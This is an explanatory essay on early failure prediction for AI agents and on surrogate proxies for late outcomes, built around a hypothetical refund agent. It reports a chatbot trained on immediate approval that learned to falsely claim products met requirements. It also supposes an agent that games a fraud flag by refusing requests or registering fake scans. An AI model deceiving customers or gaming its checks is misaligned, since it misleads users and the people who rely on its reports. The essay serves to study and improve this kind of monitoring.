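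The usual measure of such a score is the AUROC, the probability that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three failed runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two successful runs score 0.5 and 0.2. The failed run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a failed and a successful run, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

An operator also needs to know the false alarm rate at the chosen threshold, which is the share of successful runs in which the monitor raises at least one alarm. This rate grows with the number of checks. If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step and the steps are independent, it will raise a false alarm in about 26% of successful 30-step runs (1 − 0.99³⁰).

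Lead time is how much of the run remains when the alarm comes. A signal can be strongly associated with failure and still have a short lead time. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) looked for coding runs in which the agent acknowledges a conflict in its own reasoning and goes ahead without resolving it. In one run, the task stated that nothing may influence a variable U, but the agent's analysis produced two arrows pointing into U. The agent noted the contradiction, then simply reversed the arrows. A judge model flagged 16 runs for this pattern, and 15 of them failed (94%), compared with 13 of the 28 others (46%). But in the flagged runs that failed, the first flag came a median of 84% of the way through the run, about nine reasoning steps before the end.

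Even this lead time may be an overestimate, because the judge read each trajectory after the run ended. A judge reading during the run might not recognise until later that the conflict was unresolved. In 43 runs by a second model, the gap shrank to 75% against 55% and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). Counting words such as "however" and "contradicts" separated the first model's runs about as well as the judge did, although the judge was slightly more precise when both flagged the same number of runs.

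An alarm 84% of the way through a run can only prevent what the agent does in the remaining 16%. It can stop the refund agent's payment if the agent pays at the very end of the conversation, but it comes too late if the agent pays halfway through and spends the other half arranging a return label.

### Three favourable results

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, start from the observation that an agent can write fluent, confident text while going round in circles. Their score therefore combines four measurements at each step:

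- how improbable the model found its own content words, leaving out filler and numbers
- how closely the agent's message repeats one of its recent messages, in both meaning and wording
- how far the result of a tool call differs in meaning from the call
- how far the customer's reply differs in meaning from what the agent just said

The risk of a step is the largest of the four after weighting. The score for the run is then

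(1 − w) × (mean risk of the riskiest steps) + w × (highest risk of any step)

where w is a number between 0 and 1. To see why this differs from an average, take a ten-step run with eight steps at risk 0.2, one at 0.7 and one at 0.9. Its average risk is 0.32. If the riskiest fifth of the steps counts and w is 0.5, its TRACER score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85. A run with risk 0.4 at every step scores 0.4 on both measures. An average would rank the second run as riskier, and TRACER ranks the first as riskier because two bad moments may be enough to ruin a conversation.

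On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, TRACER had an AUROC between 0.673 and 0.809 for three agent models. It beat the four other measures of uncertainty in all nine combinations of model and domain. It also seemed to give early warning. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, it flagged 68% of the failed airline runs and 97% of the failed retail and telecoms runs within the first fifth of the run.

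However, these percentages count only failed runs, so a monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every run would score 100%. The AUROC gives a rough idea of the missing false alarm rate, because it can't be lower than the share of failures flagged multiplied by the share of successes not flagged. The AUROC for the retail runs was 0.673. If the early flags separate failures from successes no better than the final score does, a monitor that flags 97.3% of failures must also flag at least 31% of successes.

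*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. At each step, a model must either let the run continue or raise an alarm that identifies the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The team trained a small model with seven billion parameters on about 2,300 trajectories from mathematics, coding and general problem-solving. Some of the failures occurred naturally, and the team created others by inserting an error into a successful run and letting the agents continue.

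AgentForesight was first trained on pairs of partial trajectories that differ by one turn, the decisive error, and require opposite verdicts. It was then rewarded for placing its alarm close to the right step and for naming the right agent. In tests, it identified the exact step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised a false alarm in 2.4% of successful ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the large commercial models, identified the step in 54% of failed runs but raised false alarms in 43% of successful ones. On an outside collection of failed runs, AgentForesight found the right step 58% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4.1.

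The 2.4% probably understates the false alarm rate an operator would see. Zhang and colleagues kept a successful run only if it had no invalid tool call and no turn that strayed from its goal. They removed runs in which an agent made a mistake and later recovered, since these would teach the model to ignore warning signs. This is reasonable for training, but an operator's agents will have such runs, and they are the most likely to trigger a false alarm. On a combined measure of precision and recall for the exact step, the model scored 77 out of 100 in mathematics and 79 in coding, but 49 in general problem-solving, the domain closest to customer service.

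*Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of labelled runs. During training, its method slightly changes the predictor's weights to make the recorded runs harder to classify, then trains the predictor to classify them correctly despite the change. The predictor predicts only whether the run will fail, without identifying a step. Its weighted accuracy was above 90% on two benchmarks, one of them the AgentForesight collection.

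In an experiment from the same work, the team changed one action or tool response in recorded runs and let the agents continue. Of the continuations from failed runs, 85.7% succeeded. One different step was often enough to change the result, so a run that looks bad halfway through may still succeed.

### Why confidence becomes informative late

Agents often recover without help, and *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects early prediction of failure. The researchers gave five models a search engine, a page reader and research questions from three benchmarks. Each model attempted each question eight times and stated its confidence, from 0 to 100, at every step. The researchers also computed four measures from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words.

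At the end of a run, the model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers well, with a mean AUROC of 0.85. But none of the five signals exceeded 0.60 halfway through the run, and none reached 0.70 even at 90% of it. Combining the signals in a trained classifier didn't help, and using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62.

Li and colleagues attribute this to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with confidence of 70 and then 65. It then switched to the Nobel Prize clue, with confidence of 60, and finally combined the two clues, with confidence of 55. That search led to the right answer, Francis L. Bartels, and the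 agent's confidence rose to 95. Stopping the run when confidence fell to 55 would have ended it one step before the agent found him.

On the hardest of the three benchmarks to search, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. Before the last switch, confidence barely correlated with the final result. Five steps after it, the correlation was 0.3 to 0.5. Hard questions might cause both more switching and less informative confidence, so the team checked easy, medium and hard questions separately for one model. In all three groups, the AUROC rose from 0.49–0.57 just before the last switch to 0.74–0.82 five steps after it.

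This supports the explanation but doesn't give an operator an earlier alarm. The researchers identified the last switch by looking back over the completed run, and nobody watching a live run knows whether another switch will follow. The halfway point has the same problem, since it depends on the run's final length. Steps after the last switch are also nearer the end, when the agent has simply read more.

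The wording of the confidence question could also matter. In the main experiment, the model rated how likely the current step was to find useful information, rather than how likely the final answer was to be right. In a smaller test with one model, the team asked about the final answer and found the same late rise.

Early signals were more predictive on coding tasks, where AUROCs halfway through the run were 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. Li and colleagues suggest this is because a command that changes a file constrains later steps, whereas a search changes nothing. Coding agents did switch less often, in 50% of runs. A refund conversation is probably in between, with many lookups, which change nothing, and one payment, which changes something.

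A separate monitor may also detect more than the agent reports about itself. In one illustrative test, a second model read the partial trajectories of GLM-4.7 on one benchmark and looked for patterns such as repeated failed searches.

| Share of the run completed | AUROC of the agent's own confidence | AUROC of the external monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
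| 100% | 0.93 | 0.81 |

The monitor was more accurate until the agent finished, after which the agent's own confidence was. But 0.68 is still a weak signal, and the test covers one agent and one monitor.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

A failure predictor can achieve a high AUROC by distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two programming tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once, for a total of ten successes and ten failures.

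A predictor that uses no data from the run could give every attempt at the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task 0.9. Pairing each failed run with each successful one gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs.

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
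| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |

The credits add up to 90 out of 100, so the AUROC is 0.90. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. An operator can use the predictor to identify reliably which task is more likely to fail, but it doesn't help them decide whether to stop a run in progress.

In general, if w is the share of pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task by the same model,

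pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across tasks and models)

In the Django example, w is 0.18. It is far smaller in real collections with hundreds or thousands of tasks, at most 0.00068 in those the study analysed. In those collections, improving a monitor from useless to perfect within every task would raise the pooled figure by at most 0.0003 if nothing else changed. The usual measure therefore barely reflects how well a monitor performs within a task, which is what matters to an operator deciding whether to stop a run.

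To measure that ability, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used collections in which the same agent had attempted the same task several times. A predictor given only past failure rates reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945 on 80,000 coding runs. Monitors given the first few steps had within-task AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.55, whether they were the team's own predictors, published monitors or probes of the models' internal states. EarlyEval, a published system for predicting failure early, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, when its predictions could only have been based on the task.

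For three Llama 3 models, the signal did grow during a run, with the within-task AUROC rising from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. For a stronger coding model, Qwen3-Coder, it stayed at about 0.50. In a collection covering 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest. If this pattern holds, a monitor may become less useful when the operator upgrades the agent. The evidence is mixed, though, because among the five models that Li and colleagues tested, the one with the highest success rate also had the most informative confidence at the halfway point. Their figure doesn't compare runs of the same task.

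The study then tested how accurate a monitor must be for stopping runs early to be worthwhile. It replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and counted how many tasks the agent solved. Stopping a run that would have failed saves tokens for another attempt, but stopping one that would have succeeded wastes the tokens already used. Simulated monitors with known accuracy began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. Adding the real monitor, which read five turns, made no clear difference.

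Knowing which tasks were hard helped much more. With a budget of 2 million tokens, an agent solved 162 tasks when it chose them using another model's success rates, but only 53 when it took them in turn. The retailer could similarly send the kinds of request its agent often gets wrong straight to a person.

The thresholds of 0.84 and 0.93 are for saving tokens and shouldn't be applied to preventing harm. If a failing run might delete a customer's records, a much weaker monitor could be worth having, because preventing one such run may justify many needless interruptions. The threshold also varies a great deal when saving tokens is the only aim. On another of the study's collections, even a perfect monitor brought no benefit at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens.

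### Which results this criticism reaches

TRACER's result is the most vulnerable to confounding by task difficulty, because its AUROC compares runs of different tasks, and loops and misunderstandings are probably more common on hard ones. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did not test TRACER, but they analysed other runs on τ²-bench. Predicting each run's outcome from the same agent's other attempts at the task gave AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.90, with a median of 0.86. TRACER's range is lower, at 0.67 to 0.81. The comparison is rough because the agents differ and the analysis left out the airline tasks. Still, predicting failure from task difficulty alone, with no information about the run, could give an AUROC as high as TRACER's.

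AgentForesight's results are harder to explain by task difficulty, because knowing that a task is difficult doesn't help a monitor find the step where a run went wrong. Some of its failed runs are also altered copies of successful ones, so both versions have the same task. However, the inserted errors in these runs may be easier to spot than natural ones. The 58% result on the outside collection suggests that the monitor can also find natural errors, but that collection contains no successful runs, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

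Dream2Discern is an intermediate case. It uses the same collection, including the altered copies, but predicts only success or failure, which may be partly predictable from the difficulty of the task. Comparing repeated attempts at the same tasks would show how much of its 90% depends on the run.

The criticism also applies to the less favourable results. Li and colleagues pooled runs of different questions, so difficulty may partly explain even the 0.60 at the halfway point and the external monitor's 0.68. The evidence of a real signal is better for confidence at the end of a run, because the rise after the last switch appeared within each difficulty group. However, these groups are broad, and each still mixes easier and harder questions.

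According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, the *FailFast–RestartSmart* system trains its predictor partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, and raises no alarm in the first 20 steps. It reduced token use by 15% to 20% with a false alarm rate of 5%. Waiting 20 steps fits the finding that information about a run accumulates as it goes on, but it also means the system cannot catch failures before then, and many refund conversations would already be over.

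### When interrupting makes things worse

An accurate monitor can still reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an experiment by Vasudev and colleagues on a critic, a model that predicts failure and intervenes. The critic had done well on recorded runs, but when it acted on its predictions, it could lower the success rate by disrupting runs that would have succeeded.

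A critic that is usually right can still make an agent less successful. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 of 100 runs, and a critic flags 15 of the 20 failing runs and 12 of the 80 good ones, so 83% of its verdicts are correct. Each flag makes the agent stop and plan again. If this rescues one in five of the flagged failing runs and ruins half of the flagged good ones, the agent gains three successes and loses six, which leaves 77. The critic's accuracy doesn't depend on whether interruptions help or harm, so only a trial with real interruptions can show their net effect.

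False alarms matter more when failures are rare. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, about 62% of runs failed. Raising an alarm if confidence was below 80 at the halfway point caught 62% of the failures, and 68% of alarms were correct. These averages imply that roughly 48% of successful runs were also flagged. Suppose the retailer's agent has 1,000 runs a day that end in a refund and another 100 that fail because it gives up on a customer who was entitled to one. With the same error rates, the monitor would flag 62 of the 100 failures and about 480 of the other runs, so only one alarm in nine would be correct. Passing every flagged customer to a person would be worthwhile only if rescuing a failing run did almost eight times as much good as a needless interruption did harm.

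Waiting until the run ends may be better when the agent can start again. Li and colleagues compared two existing methods on the same research questions. One makes the agent stop and reconsider during the run whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. The other lets the agent finish and, if its final confidence is low, restarts it with a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong. With a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate for both models and on all three benchmarks.

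This works for research because abandoning a search wastes only time and computing power. A refund agent that reports low confidence at the end of a run may already have paid. The retailer could get some of the same benefit by having the agent prepare the whole refund and state its confidence before paying. The confidence report would then come when it is most informative, but still before the irreversible payment.

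### What these predictors count as failure

All of these experiments judge whether a run failed by its result when it ends. Li and colleagues compared the final answer with a reference answer, and τ²-bench checks the final state of its simulated world. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no action touched a system outside the agents' workspace, so there was hardly any way for harm to appear later.

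By this standard, the retailer's ten wrong refunds a day would all count as successes, and a predictor trained on end-of-run results would learn to classify conversations that lead to such refunds as safe.

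## Can an early signal stand in for the late outcome?

Waiting 30 days to learn of each error is expensive, so the retailer will look for something it can measure sooner. Suppose that seven days after each refund, a program flags the case if the carrier has not scanned a parcel or if the parcel weighs too little for the order. The program flags all five of the day's parcels that never arrive. It also flags one of the five that hold a cheaper item, because that item is lighter. It flags 5% of the 990 good refunds, mostly because some customers are slow to post their parcels.

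That makes about 56 flags a day (6 + 49.5), of which 6 are actual errors, and 4 of the 10 errors go unflagged. Only about one flag in nine is right, but a worker who checked 56 randomly chosen refunds a day would find a wrong one only about every second day. If the retailer recovered the full $200 in each of the six cases, investigating the flags would pay as long as each investigation cost less than about $21. The four unflagged errors would still cost $800 a day.

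The retailer could also use the flag to judge the agent itself. If a new version of the agent produces fewer flags, it presumably grants fewer wrong refunds, and the retailer would know this after a week instead of a month. Most of the theory is about this use, which requires the proxy to meet stricter conditions.

### Prentice's criterion

The theory comes from medicine. A trial may need years to show whether a cancer drug helps patients live longer, so researchers would like to measure tumour size instead. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, calls an early measurement a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects that measurement is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. He argues that a correlation between the measurement and the outcome isn't enough.

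He turns this into two conditions. In simplified form, with W for the treatment, S for the proxy and Y for the outcome, they are

- P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S): once we know the proxy, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome.
- P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y): the proxy tells us something about the outcome.

For the retailer, W is the version of the agent, S is the flag and Y is whether the refund was wrong. Under the current version, about 11% of flagged refunds are wrong (6 of 55.5), as are about 0.4% of the others (4 of 944.5). The first condition requires both percentages to stay the same under the new version. The number of wrong refunds can then change only because the number of flags changes.

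The condition fails if the treatment affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the proxy. For example, a drug might shrink tumours but also be toxic enough to kill patients. A proxy can therefore be valid for comparing some treatments but not others. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which may serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood-pressure drugs but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, the retailer's flag might be valid for comparing two versions of the agent that differ in how they look up orders, but not two that differ in what they tell customers about packing a parcel.

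Few proxies meet this standard. *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials* argues that the fundamental problem is the criterion itself and proposes a different way to validate surrogates. Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's conditions match his definition only for binary outcomes. The retailer's outcome is binary, since a refund is either right or wrong. The criterion is still useful because it shows the need to check whether cases with the same early signal turn out the same way under both treatments.

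### The surrogate index

One signal rarely captures every route from a treatment to its outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several. They take past cases whose outcomes are known and calculate the average outcome for each combination of early signals. That average is the surrogate index:

index(s) = E[Y | S = s], estimated from past cases

In a new experiment, researchers compute the index for everyone in the treated and control groups. The difference between the two groups' averages is the estimated effect on the late outcome. The full method also adjusts for characteristics that people had before the treatment.

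With a single flag, the retailer's index has only two values, 0.108 for a flagged refund and 0.0042 for any other. Suppose a new version of the agent grants 1,000 refunds in a trial and gets 30 flags. The expected number of wrong refunds is

30 × 0.108 + 970 × 0.0042 ≈ 7.3

compared with 10 for the current version. The retailer has this estimate after seven days.

The method is correct under three assumptions. Assignment to treatment must be as good as random, which the retailer can ensure by choosing at random which version serves each customer. Prentice's criterion must hold. And the past cases must be comparable with the new ones, so that a given signal implies the same average outcome in both. Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions can't be tested jointly with the data the method uses, because the past cases don't show who received the treatment and the new cases don't yet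 have outcomes.

More signals make the second assumption more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who wants to predict purchases from clicks. Clicks predict purchases when advertisements are informative, because people who click are often interested in the product, but a clickbait advertisement draws clicks from people who are not interested. Adding the time visitors spend on the website would reveal at least some of the difference. For the retailer, a photograph of the goods at the drop-off point might reveal some cheaper items that weigh the right amount.

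### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. The trial in Riverside randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. The programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set this result aside and tried to predict it from the first few quarters of data. They built the index from the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego.

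| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Prediction from the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index came within 0.3 points of the true effect, seven and a half years before the full result was available. Assuming that the effect so far would last gave almost twice the true figure. The Riverside programme urged people to take any job they could find, so employment rose quickly and the advantage then faded. The index accounted for this fading because it was built from records of people whose early jobs had often not lasted.

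The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy in one respect. The outcome was an average over all 36 quarters, including the six used to predict it. The retailer's flag has no such overlap with the inspection that follows it.

Because the researchers had the full data, they could also check the assumptions. With six quarters of signals, they found no clear violation of Prentice's criterion, but comparability failed. Among people with the same characteristics and early work history, later employment differed between Riverside and the other places by about one percentage point, more than chance would explain. The prediction was still close, but nobody could have known that in advance. Without assuming Prentice's criterion, the data after six quarters are compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. Without assuming comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. Both ranges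 include zero, so the data alone can't show whether the programme helped.

### The surrogate paradox

A proxy can also improve while the true outcome gets worse. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, define the surrogate paradox as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the true outcome, yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse. In a well-known medical example, doctors expected drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats to save lives, because patients with irregular heartbeats die more often, but later trials showed that the drugs increased mortality.

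The retailer's new version with 30 flags could be such a case. Suppose it gets fewer flags because it tells customers what the parcel should weigh and that they should post it within a week. Honest customers then post sooner, but dishonest ones learn how to make a parcel look right, and a few more of them try it.

| | Flagged refunds | Wrong among them | Other refunds | Wrong among them | Total wrong |
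|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 55.5 | 6 | 944.5 | 4 | 10 |
| New version, as the index predicts | 30 | 3.2 | 970 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| New version, in fact | 30 | 2 | 970 | 10 | 12 |

Under the new version, the share of wrong refunds among those without a flag has more than doubled, to 1.0%, which violates Prentice's criterion. Someone who checked only the correlation between flags and wrong refunds would miss this, because flagged refunds are still more likely to be wrong (6.7%) than unflagged ones.

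The paradox can also arise when something else causes both the proxy and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how such confounding makes estimates based on surrogates too optimistic, and how a change could raise short-term engagement with a service while lowering long-term retention. Suppose some of the retailer's customers send a photograph of the goods unasked, and these customers are nearly always honest, so a photograph is good evidence that a refund is right. If the agent starts demanding photographs from everyone, it will receive many more of them, but customers will be no more honest than before.

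The best evidence on how often early and late results disagree comes from online platforms, which run thousands of experiments a year and can wait for the long-run result of only a few. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought that effects rarely change sign. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Microsoft could not find one experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

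In the exceptions, the change increased activity that looked like satisfaction but wasn't. Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users, which mostly affected clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After one month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Bing deliberately made its search results worse, and users at first put more effort into refining their queries, then came back less often. The participants also named pricing and aggressive ways of making money from games as exceptions.

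The 95% may overstate how safe proxies are for an agent. Two months is a short time for some effects, and Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies usually stop experiments with very large effects early, so those rarely have long-run results. In many of these tests, the proxy is also an early reading of the same quantity as the outcome, such as daily users this week for daily users next quarter. Workshop participants found this simple proxy hard to improve on, but less suitable for rare, one-off events such as booking a trip. A wrong refund is also a rare, one-off event, and there is no early reading of what the warehouse will find in the returned parcel.

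A proxy that is valid on average can still fail for individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes a treatment that kills some of the people who take it, even though it prevents strokes in everyone and fewer strokes mean a longer life for everyone. A retailer can ignore such cases if they average out and it is using flags to compare versions of its agent, but not if it charges flagged customers' cards again, because eight of every nine flagged customers are honest.

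### Approval given at once

The easiest signal to collect about an agent is whether the person it served was pleased. Developers also train language models on this signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. They usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens if evaluators learn the consequences before they judge a chatbot. They trained shopping chatbots that could see the features of three products, while the customer could not. In the RLHF condition, the evaluator judged the chatbot after the customer had decided what to buy. In the reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) condition, a model first simulated what happened next, such as the customer finding out that the television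 lacked the required 8K resolution. A larger language model played both the customer and the evaluator in both conditions.

The team then recruited 200 people to try the two kinds of chatbot, 100 for each, across ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

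| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The utility score was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The utility difference of 0.59 is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

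The two immediate ratings are practically equal, so a company that chose between these chatbots by asking customers at the end of the conversation would have no reason to prefer the better one. The immediate rating clearly fails Prentice's criterion, because equally satisfied customers fared very differently depending on which chatbot advised them. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback had learned to claim that products met requirements when they did not. With the other chatbot, the immediate rating did correlate with true utility. Whether the rating was a useful proxy therefore depended on how the chatbot was trained.

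The experiment is limited because participants shopped for what the researchers assigned, read answers prepared in advance, and learned the outcome within the same session. The chatbots were also small models by current standards. A real buyer who finds the fault after three weeks may react differently, but there is no obvious reason why the delay would make the immediate rating more informative.

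Customer satisfaction is a misleading signal for the refund agent, because a wrong refund pleases the customer. Suppose 95% of customers who get a correct refund say they are satisfied, compared with 99% of those who get a wrong one. If the retailer investigates the dissatisfied customers, it will look into about 50 cases a day and find one wrong refund every ten days. If it chose 50 cases a day at random, it would find one every two days.

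Judging the agent by satisfaction would do more damage. Suppose the agent also correctly refuses 50 requests a day, and only 20% of those customers are satisfied. Overall satisfaction is then 91%. Granting all 50 would raise satisfaction to 95%, but it would also raise wrong refunds from 10 to 60 a day and their cost from $2,000 to $12,000.

Asking the same customers again later would not help the retailer. In the shopping experiment, customers bear the cost of a bad purchase and revise their ratings after learning the truth, but a customer who mailed a brick knew the truth from the start and is still pleased after 30 days. The retailer needs the later judgement to come from someone who bears the cost or can see the evidence, which here means the warehouse.

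### Passing tests

In software, tests seem to be a much more reliable proxy than approval. A test runs the code and compares the result with the expected one, so the agent can't pass it by being persuasive. Tests are still an early signal, though, because the owner of the code wants a program that works in use and that people can keep changing.

The two-step experiment by Patel and colleagues, described in the opening section, can serve as a check of Prentice's criterion. The agent's version and the human original had passed the same tests, so if passing were a valid surrogate for how well later work goes, the follow-on task would fail equally often on both. But in most pairings of model and benchmark, it failed more often on the agent's code. Who wrote the code therefore affects later work in some way the tests don't detect, perhaps through how the code is organised or how easy it is to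 read.

The gap did not appear in every pairing, so the tests' value as a proxy seems to vary with the model and the kind of task. Even with the largest gap, about 13 points, passing tests is still a strong signal, since code that fails its tests would presumably do much worse. The results suggest using tests to reject bad code, but with more caution when judging whether an agent's code is as good as a person's. A maintainer deciding whether to merge a change also considers things that few tests measure, such as whether it duplicates existing code. The maintainer's decision comes after the test result but before any problems the code causes, so it is also a proxy, and it is based on more of the relevant information.

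Who chose the test also matters. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs in which an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. In both, the agent did some testing and produced a faster query. In one run, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish on the real database and compared the two outputs. In the other, it created a new database and never made the comparison on the real one, so its testing could not have revealed that its query was wrong.

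When tests are missing or slow, a developer might have a model score the run instead. Kwok and colleagues evaluated such scores on pairs of attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed. The scores correctly identified the successful attempt in 73% to 78% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Success in that benchmark means passing the final tests, which are themselves a proxy for the late outcome, so the scores also miss whatever the tests fail to measure.

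### Simulated consequences

A system can predict the late outcome by simulating an action's consequences, instead of measuring an early signal. RLHS does this during training, and the argument for it doesn't depend on the simulation being accurate.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, and the one on offer probably lacks 8K. Buying the right product has a value of 1 to the customer, buying the wrong one −1, and buying nothing 0. If a chatbot says the television has 8K and the customer becomes 90% sure of this, the purchase looks worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase, which is worth 0, so immediate feedback rewards the false claim.

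A simulator that never reads the chatbot's claim might estimate a 10% chance of 8K. The purchase then has an expected value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, so the honest answer scores higher. With a less accurate estimate of 30%, the value is −0.4 and the honest answer still scores higher. If the simulator is badly wrong and estimates 60%, it will reward the bad purchase. But the chatbot can't raise that estimate by making its claim more persuasive, so learning to persuade wouldn't increase its reward. Liang and colleagues' theoretical argument relies on keeping the prediction separate from the conversation in this way.

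An operator could use the same idea at run time by simulating the result of a refund before paying it. This is harder than the problem in the experiment, where the shop's data already showed whether a television had 8K. A simulator could correctly predict that the payment will succeed and that the order will show as refunded. But it would have nothing better than the customer's history to predict what they will put in the parcel next week, which is the outcome that matters.

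Errors are also more likely to accumulate in longer forecasts. If a simulator predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and any wrong step makes the rest of the forecast wrong, a five-step forecast is entirely correct 77% of the time, a ten-step forecast 60% and a twenty-step forecast 36%. Real simulators may do better if later steps don't depend on the earlier mistake, or worse if a mistake leads to situations they predict less accurately. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complicated long-term processes.

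Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a simulator, as it is of a gate. The retailer would need to know how many of the ten wrong refunds the simulator predicts and how many honest customers it flags.

### Why a proxy decays

A proxy can stop being valid when people or agents respond to it. Athey and colleagues compare this to teaching to the test, where pupils' scores rise without a matching gain in what they know. Sigerson and colleagues give an example from online platforms, where past experiments may show that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team that then sends every user a notification on day 7 will raise activity that day and break its relationship with activity on day 60.

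Selection alone weakens a proxy, even if nobody tries to game it. Suppose the retailer tries many versions of the agent and keeps the one with the best proxy score. That version probably is better than average, and it probably was also lucky in ways that the proxy counts and the outcome doesn't. If true quality and this error are independent and normally distributed with variances q and e, then

expected true advantage = q / (q + e) × apparent advantage

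With q = e, a version that looks 4 points better than average is actually about 2 points better. The more versions the retailer tries, the further ahead the winner looks, and half of that lead is still error. In this simple case the winner is still the best choice, and the retailer's only mistake is to overestimate how good it is.

Training is more dangerous because it can produce behaviour that raises the proxy and harms the outcome. When Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell until it was negative. Satisfaction and utility were closer early in training. A developer who had validated the proxy then and afterwards watched only satisfaction would have seen continuous improvement.

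Suppose the retailer trains its agent to get fewer flags, and they fall from 56 a day to 28. The agent may have learned to refuse half of the requests that would have led to a flag. It would then refuse 3 wrong refunds and about 25 right ones, leaving 7 wrong refunds. Or it may have learned to issue return labels that register a scan as soon as the customer prints them. Half of the flags would then disappear, but the agent would grant the same refunds as before, including all 10 wrong ones, 7 of them now without a flag. The flag count is the same in both cases. The number of refusals would give the retailer a hint, but it would have to check what arrives at the warehouse to know which case it is in.

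### Re-checking a proxy on matured cases

After 30 days, the retailer can tell whether the agent really improved or only learned to avoid flags by comparing each refund's flag with its outcome. In a month of refunds with known outcomes, about 120 of the unflagged ones would be wrong in the first case and about 210 in the second. The comparison needs each flag as it stood on day 7. If the program updates its flags when new information arrives, the updated flags will make the proxy look better than it was on day 7.

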